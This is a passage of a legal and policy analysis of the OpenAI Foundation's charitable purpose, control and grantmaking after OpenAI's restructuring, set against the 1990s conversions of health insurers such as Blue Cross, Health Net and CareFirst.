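PacifiCare is the clearest case of a bad price. FHP's value might have grown over two years through good management, but no insurer becomes 125 times more valuable in one year. The American Prospect attributes the low valuations to regulators sometimes counting only tangible property and leaving out the company's name, its contracts with doctors and its list of subscribers. The article's author had campaigned against these deals, but the criticism is specific and the gap in value is very large.

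Health Net was California's second-largest health maintenance organisation, an insurer that provides care through its own network of doctors. Its chairman, Roger Greaves, argued that it had to convert because a nonprofit couldn't raise capital from investors after heavy losses. In an early version of the plan, 32 managers would have taken control in exchange for a $108 million contribution to charity. They would have put up only $1.5 million, and Health Net would have paid the rest over 15 years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Buyout Team Resists Offers for Health Net*. Humana, a hospital company, offered $225 million.

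The Maryland Insurance Administration (2003) cited Health Net as an example of self-enrichment. Health Net's board had agreed to sell the business to insiders for $127 million, although the investment bank Salomon Brothers valued it at $250 million to $300 million. Pressure from the state and rival bidders raised the terms to $300 million plus 80% of the equity, all for the new California Wellness Foundation. The managers still bought the other 20% for $1.5 million, and by April 1996 those shares were worth about $315 million. The equity stake therefore gave the charity most of the value, and the managers' cheap shares account for much of what it missed.

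CareFirst, the Blue Cross insurer for Maryland, Delaware and the District of Columbia, agreed in 2001 to convert and sell itself to WellPoint for $1.37 billion. The price was 19% to 24% below the independent valuations. Maryland's insurance commissioner, Steven Larsen, rejected the deal in March 2003. According to the Maryland Department of Legislative Services' *Study of CareFirst and the Laws Affecting Nonprofit Health Service Plans* (2003), he found that the auction was flawed and that CareFirst's board had ignored its mission of offering insurance at "minimum cost and expense".

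Larsen also objected that CareFirst's executives were to receive $68 million, which WellPoint acknowledged it would have been willing to pay for the company itself. CareFirst's bankers had told the board that the price was fair, but most of their fee depended on giving that opinion. California relied on a similar assurance about OpenAI's deal, and such an opinion is much better evidence when the bankers earn the same fee whatever opinion they give.

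Maryland's legislature then barred CareFirst from converting for five years and replaced its board, as Capital News Service's *Maryland, District Battle Over CareFirst's Future* (2003) reported. In 2004, Washington State also refused to let another Blue Cross insurer, Premera, convert, and the decision survived an appeal.

### Independence and purpose

Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation told The Chronicle of Philanthropy in January 2026 that the 1990s cases established the principle that a charity's assets belong to the public and need independent governance. Her foundation belongs to a coalition critical of OpenAI. The Chronicle contrasts OpenAI with the California foundations, which the converted companies do not govern.

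The foundations' separation from Blue Cross was contested and at first incomplete. Blue Cross's 1994 plan would have made its old directors the board of the new foundation and let the foundation spend money on politics or on research for the company. Under the final terms, new, independent members found with the help of three search firms held a majority on the Endowment's board, but former Blue Cross directors still held a majority on the HealthCare Foundation's board. The state banned the HealthCare Foundation from political activity and imposed strict conflict-of-interest rules, which the foundation could not change without the attorney general's approval.

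The California foundations stayed close to Blue Cross's old purpose but changed the method. Blue Cross had sold affordable coverage. The Endowment makes grants "to expand access to affordable, quality health care for underserved individuals and communities", according to The Center for Health Design's *California Endowment*. The HealthCare Foundation works on how California pays for and delivers care, especially for people with low incomes.

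Other states were less strict about keeping the money close to its original purpose. Wisconsin's Blue Cross gave $250 million to two medical schools, and Virginia put $175 million from its insurer into the state's general fund. Governing treats the duty to stay close to the original purpose as an application of cy pres, but Virginia's deal shows that a state can disregard it when nobody with the power to object does.

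### How well the comparison fits OpenAI

The OpenAI Foundation has more in common with Blue Cross in 1993 than with the California foundations as they stood after 1996, which critics usually compare it to. Blue Cross was a nonprofit that moved its business into a company, sold shares to investors, shared directors with the company and said that it had kept control. California approved that arrangement but later decided that it had failed to protect the charitable assets. This precedent weakens the argument that retained control is enough to protect the assets. It is also a reason to think that the rights California's attorney general reserved in 2025 matter.

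Control matters more to the OpenAI Foundation's charitable purpose than it did to Blue Cross's. Mendoza considered Blue Cross's public benefit work in 1993 minimal, whereas the Foundation can use its control to halt the release of a dangerous model, which is directly relevant to its purpose. An insurer's charity loses little by selling its votes and paying for clinics instead, but the Foundation would lose a position inside the company that Chan Loui thought money could not fully replace. This counts against separating the Foundation completely from the company, as was done with the insurers.

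The insurers were easier to value than OpenAI. WellPoint had subscribers, 1992 earnings of $142.8 million and a daily share price, yet serious estimates still differed by billions of dollars. OpenAI had no public share price in October 2025, and the precedents can't be used to set a percentage for a claim like the residual interest. But they are a reason to distrust a first offer, especially from insiders, and to look for rival bids and independent valuations.

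The conversions also don't show that the nonprofit should have received all of OpenAI. Everyone agreed that 100% of CareFirst's fair value was a public asset, but CareFirst had no outside shareholders. WellPoint had outside shareholders by 1996, and they kept the fifth of the company they had bought. OpenAI's investors also had claims, so the precedents don't settle how much of the company belonged to the nonprofit.

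The regulators' procedures are a better guide. Maryland law allowed approval only if the deal was in the public interest, and the companies had to prove that it was. Larsen held 15 days of hearings and published his reasoning. His advisers tested CareFirst's claim that it needed to convert to raise capital, and concluded that it could meet its spending needs without converting. OpenAI's claim to need outside capital is much stronger, but the public has no report like Larsen's to help it check the price.

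Some observers prefer to compare OpenAI with companies that foundations own permanently. Their usual example is Denmark's Novo Nordisk Foundation, which controls companies that make widely used diabetes and weight-loss drugs and spends its returns on research and global health. Such arrangements are more common in Europe, although the Hershey trust, which Daniel Hemel described at the Musk trial, is an American example. On this view, the OpenAI Foundation chose a lasting form of ownership rather than leaving a conversion half finished. OpenAI's chair, Bret Taylor, argued that the charity grows richer under this arrangement as the company succeeds.

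Critics reply that Novo Nordisk's foundation has a fully independent board and makes large, predictable grants every year. OpenAI's Foundation has neither an independent board nor a minimum payout. Almost all its wealth is also in one company, so the coalition wants it to diversify. OpenAI's Foundation could do this and keep control through its Class N shares, whereas the California HealthCare Foundation had to give up its influence as it reduced its holding.

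The Novo Nordisk comparison is therefore most useful for judging how the Foundation is run. It offers little help in judging whether the Foundation received enough shares in exchange for its older claim on the company's profits.

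## Must the Foundation's money serve its original purpose?

The Foundation's directors may spend its money only on its charitable purpose. How much freedom that leaves them depends first on the wording of its certificate of incorporation, which has changed since 2015.

### The wording of the purpose

OpenAI's original certificate of incorporation, filed in Delaware in December 2015, defined the charity's purpose as funding the research, development and distribution of AI technology. The technology was to benefit the public, and OpenAI would seek to open-source it when applicable. The statement of purpose had no reference to AGI or safety.

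In spring 2025 Chan Loui quoted the later certificate in ProMarket, a University of Chicago publication. Under its main clause, the charity's purpose is "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity", including by conducting or funding AI research. The charity may also support efforts to "safely develop and distribute such technology and its associated benefits". Examples include analysing AI's effects on society and supporting "related educational, economic, and safety policy research and initiatives". The aim of distributing the technology for the public benefit replaced the earlier aim of open-sourcing it.

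Critics often interpret this as a safety-centred mission. That reading has a good basis in the main clause, because AGI that caused a catastrophe would not benefit all of humanity. However, the words "safely" and "safety" appear only in the sentence about what the charity may do, alongside education and economics. Safety is therefore a necessary part of the purpose, but not the only proper use of the money.

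The *OpenAI Report Card* criticizes OpenAI for removing "safety" from its mission statement during the restructuring. A mission statement is different from the legal purpose, and the main clause of the certificate already lacked the word "safety" when Chan Loui quoted it.

Chan Loui wrote that a charity needs a court's permission to change its overall purpose, at least for assets already devoted to the old one. Under that rule, the 2015 purpose might still apply to assets that grew out of the early donations. OpenAI could answer that the new wording only clarified the old. The difference between the two texts would matter most for grants unrelated to AI technology, which fit the 2015 text even less well than the later one.

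### The argument of February 2025

Chan Loui and Jill Horwitz made their main argument about purpose in *OpenAI Conversion Sheds Nonprofit Purpose Without Justification* (Bloomberg Law, 2025), an article on the December 2024 plan to turn the nonprofit into a grantmaker in fields "such as health care, education, and science".

The scholars started from the rule that a charity's founders make a public promise when they state its purpose, and that the board cannot withdraw this promise on its own. The state attorney general takes part in any change, and a court must usually approve it. Under cy pres, the court first decides whether the existing purpose has become unlawful, impossible, impracticable or wasteful. If it has, the court then decides whether the proposed replacement is as close to that purpose as possible.

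Chan Loui and Horwitz thought OpenAI would probably fail at both stages. Its purpose was plainly neither unlawful nor impossible. A purpose is legally wasteful when the charity has more money than the purpose needs, and OpenAI was arguing that it had too little. The remaining ground was impracticability, which they called ill-defined and rarely applied. They doubted that investors' dislike of nonprofit constraints would persuade a court, since the purpose was to protect humanity, not to win the race to AGI. Even if a court accepted that the purpose had to change, OpenAI would probably fail at the second stage, because grants for health care, education and science had little to do with the specific goal of ensuring that AGI benefits everyone.

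OpenAI's best answer is that it cannot protect anyone if it falls behind in the AI race. In its Charter, a public statement of principles, OpenAI wrote that it "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to be effective. But it also committed there to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that comes close to AGI first, and to help that project instead. That commitment makes sense only if the mission can succeed without OpenAI winning. A shortage of capital might also make nonprofit *control* impracticable while leaving the purpose achievable, since a rich charity with no AI company could still pay for safety research.

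Chan Loui and Horwitz accepted that the nonprofit could give up control and still serve roughly its old purpose, on three conditions:

- It had to receive fair market value, including compensation for its lost control and a share in OpenAI's expected growth, and enough cash to operate.
- More than half of its directors had to have no economic interest in OpenAI or its partners.
- Its new activities had to include monitoring, evaluating and reporting on AI companies, including OpenAI.

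The third condition would have made the nonprofit an outside watchdog, a role much closer to the certificate's wording than general grantmaking.

### Did only the activities change?

As Chan Loui understood it, OpenAI defended the December 2024 plan by arguing that only the nonprofit's activities would change, and that the nonprofit would still benefit humanity by spending its share of the profits on good causes. She found this argument plausible for a charity with a general purpose, but thought OpenAI's purpose was "uniquely and very specifically tied to its control" of the business.

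This claim goes further than the certificate, whose purpose clause names no subsidiary and allows the charity to work by funding research alone. Chan Loui relied partly on the nonprofit's main work, overseeing the company's development of AGI, but that is itself an activity. The claim is also hard to reconcile with the three conditions, under which the nonprofit could have operated without control of the company. Her argument is stronger when it rests on the certificate's text, which requires the charity to ensure that AGI benefits humanity. Money for schools or hospitals may benefit humanity without doing that.

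After OpenAI dropped that plan, its lawyers answered a group of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations that had asked California to intervene. In OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (May 15, 2025), they wrote that the charity's mission and control would stay the same, and that nobody had diverted its charitable assets, which were mainly its equity interests in the business. They did not argue that the charity could change its purpose.

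They also presented a wide range of projects as part of the mission, including AI tools for journalists, a free course in AI literacy, and technology and entrepreneurship training for young people of colour. They reasoned that AGI cannot benefit everyone unless everyone can use it, which has some support in the certificate's words about distributing AI's "associated benefits". But the fields listed in the letter (health, education, public services and scientific discovery) were close to those in the December 2024 plan. OpenAI had restored the nonprofit's control but had not narrowed what the nonprofit's money might pay for.

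Chan Loui discussed the reversal in 80,000 Hours' *Did OpenAI give up, or is this just a new trap?*, recorded on May 6, 2025, nine days before the letter. She said the nonprofit's purpose from the beginning had been "to control the development of AGI from the inside". Under the old plan, she said, it would have become a typical corporate foundation, and OpenAI had "never mentioned" that purpose. So she welcomed the news, but wanted to see what rights would back the promise of control.

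### The hospital that wanted to run clinics

A California appeals court considered a similar dispute in *Queen of Angels Hospital v. Younger* (1977). A nonprofit leased its Los Angeles hospital to a for-profit operator and planned to spend much of the rent on outpatient clinics for the poor. The attorney general objected, and the court agreed that the nonprofit could not give up the hospital in favour of clinics, though it could spend some of its money on other charitable work. The court ruled this way even though the clinics were charitable and would treat the sick, and the nonprofit's articles of incorporation allowed it to do more than run a hospital.

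The December 2024 plan looks weak by this standard. OpenAI's nonprofit would have handed over its main operation and used the proceeds for other charitable work, some of it further from its purpose than running clinics is from running a hospital. OpenAI could reply that the nonprofit's certificate describes a result, which a charity can pursue in many ways, rather than a particular activity like running a hospital. The nonprofit is also a Delaware corporation, and OpenAI's lawyers left open in their letter which state's law applies.

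The lawyers rejected the petitioners' comparison with the health-care conversions of the 1990s, partly because those cases relied on statutes about health facilities. That objection does not apply to *Queen of Angels*, which rested on general principles of charitable trust.

The final deal is much easier to defend under the same ruling. The Foundation kept its purpose and its control of the company, so it resembles a hospital that stays open and also runs clinics. It did not need to ask a court for a new purpose under cy pres. The dispute is now about whether particular grants fit the original purpose and whether the Foundation actually uses its control.

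### What the Foundation pays for

When the deal closed in October 2025, Taylor announced a $25 billion commitment to curing diseases and to "AI resilience", meaning protection against the risks of AI. Newsday reported that OpenAI gave no time frame. In March 2026, Taylor wrote in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* that he expected the Foundation to invest at least $1 billion over the following year, and he added jobs and community programmes to the two areas.

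The Foundation's first grants were small and had little to do with either area. In December 2025, it awarded 208 community organisations $40.5 million to spend as they chose, according to its *Update on the People-First AI Fund*. These grants made up nearly all of the $41 million the Foundation gave in 2025.

The 2026 programmes are larger and more varied. Zaremba's *Resilience in the age of AI* gives the sums for Alzheimer's disease and AI resilience, and Mahajan and Trefethen's *Public Data for Health* (2026) gives the sum for scientific data. Zaremba, Mahajan and Trefethen all run programmes at the Foundation or write for it. The figure for jobs comes from Sources' *OpenAI's quiet co-founder steps out*, and the figure for hepatitis C comes from Fierce Healthcare's *Common Health Coalition secures $100M from OpenAI Foundation*. The total for community grants includes the 2025 awards, a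 further $9.5 million, and the $50 million in the OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026).

A narrow reading of the purpose requires a grant to help make advanced AI itself safe and beneficial. A broad reading also allows grants for using AI to help people or for helping society adapt to AI, but it still excludes charity with no link to AI.

| Programme | Published sum | Fits a narrow reading? | Fits a broad reading? |
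|---|---|---|---|
| AI for Alzheimer's research | $100 million | No | Yes |
| Public scientific data | More than $125 million | No | Yes |
| Hepatitis C cure rates | $100 million | No | Doubtful |
| AI resilience | More than $130 million | Model safety does; the rest is arguable | Yes |
| Jobs and economic futures | $250 million | Arguable | Yes |
| Community grants | $100 million | No | Depends on how recipients use the money |

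Excluding the 2025 awards, these sums total about $765 million, roughly three-quarters of the $1 billion in commitments that IT之家 reported in December 2026. About 42% of the $765 million is for health and 17% is for AI resilience. The resilience figure dates from June, when the Foundation was still finalising those grants, so the proportions may have changed.

Research on model safety fits the purpose on any reading. Zaremba wants to fund independent institutions that evaluate AI models, which comes close to the watchdog role that Chan Loui and Horwitz described. But AI resilience also covers biosecurity, cybersecurity and the effects of AI on young people, so only an unpublished share of the $130 million goes to model safety. To explain the wider scope, Zaremba wrote that OpenAI's early team had thought the benefits of AI depended mainly on solving alignment, the problem of making AI systems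 do what people intend. The Foundation now considers alignment "only one part of the puzzle".

The certificate mentions economic research and initiatives by name, which gives the jobs programme unusually direct support. The case for disease research depends on its link to AI. One of the data grants, for example, pays for open datasets and competitions that test whether AI models can predict how the body absorbs drugs, which is arguably AI research as well as medicine. Mahajan and Trefethen also argue that this work suits the Foundation because no single institution has enough incentive to pay for such data. That is a good reason for *some* charity to pay, but it doesn't connect the grants to AGI.

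Hepatitis C is a harder case because effective cures already exist. The grant aims to at least double cure rates in eight states over two years by getting treatment to more patients. The Foundation could argue that AI will soon produce many new cures, and that health systems must learn to deliver them. But if that argument is enough, almost any health programme would qualify, and the purpose would hardly limit the directors.

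The unrestricted community grants raise a similar difficulty. The Foundation chose the 2026 recipients because they were exploring how AI could help their communities, though they may use any AI tool or none. This freedom keeps the fund from becoming a way to market OpenAI's products, but it also means the Foundation cannot be sure the money will serve its purpose.

None of the three UCLA scholars appears to have published an assessment of these grants, and their earlier criticism concerned a plan under which the charity would have lost control. The fullest outside review comes from the advocacy group Not For Private Gain (2026), which judged the Foundation's grant areas to be aligned with its mission, even though it called the restructuring a major loss for the public.

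One of its main concerns was instead that the Foundation was paying for projects the company would otherwise have funded. The Foundation became a founding partner of RAISE US, a nonprofit that helps workers adapt to AI, while Amazon, Anthropic and Microsoft appeared to contribute from their businesses. Such a grant can fit the purpose and still be improper if it mainly saves the company money.

Not For Private Gain considered oversight of the company more important than grants. At the Musk trial, Zico Kolter, who chairs the Foundation's safety committee, testified that the committee had twice formally asked for a model's release to be delayed. This is evidence that the Foundation does use its control. But Taylor testified that the Foundation was a "grantmaking organization" and that the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". In September 2026, Not For Private Gain found no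 public sign that the Foundation had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company. If the purpose is to guide AGI from the inside, as Chan Loui believes, even excellent grants can't make up for weak oversight.

### Why the Foundation need not pay out 5%

If the Foundation had to meet the 5% payout rule for private foundations, it would owe $8.35 billion a year on assets of $167 billion. That is about 200 times what it granted in 2025, though the comparison is unfair because it received its new shares only in late October. A private foundation would count assets only for the part of the year it held them, and would have until the end of the following year to pay.

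The $1 billion planned in March 2026 is a fairer measure, but it is still about an eighth of $8.35 billion. At $1 billion a year, the Foundation would need at least 25 years to fulfil its $25 billion commitment, compared with three years at $8.35 billion a year. Not For Private Gain found the slow pace surprising because Sam Altman expected OpenAI to have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of 2026.

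The Foundation is exempt from the rule because it is a public charity. Congress aimed the rule at foundations that depend on a few rich donors and might otherwise hold their money indefinitely. Public charities usually have to keep raising money from the public, which gives them a reason to spend it. The Foundation's wealth comes almost entirely from one company, so the reasoning behind the rule applies to it more than its tax category suggests.

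State law sets no percentage or deadline either. The directors have some good reasons to wait, since the staff is new and the shares may rise. Those reasons weaken if Wiblin is right about the value of spending before AGI arrives.

### Who can enforce the purpose?

The two attorneys general remain the main enforcers. California's 2025 agreement also lets it hire experts at the Foundation's expense and requires the company to publish a report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year.

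Private enforcement is rare. An attorney general can allow a private person, called a relator, to sue on the state's behalf. Musk applied for this status in California, but the attorney general's office refused, as OpenAI's lawyers pointed out in their letter. He sued as a donor instead and lost because he filed too late. Courts sometimes also hear people with a special interest in a charity, such as the residents of a nursing home that its directors want to close. They look for a small group with a direct stake, but the Foundation's intended beneficiary is "all of humanity."

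A charity's directors can usually sue as well. But nearly all of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, and they would be challenging decisions that they or their colleagues had made.

An attorney general would have a strong case if the Foundation formally dropped its purpose or gave up control of the company to become a general grantmaker. A challenge to the hepatitis C grant would be much harder to win, because courts give directors wide discretion over how to pursue a purpose. So unless a grant is plainly unrelated to AI, the Foundation's board will mostly decide whether to follow the narrow or the broad reading.
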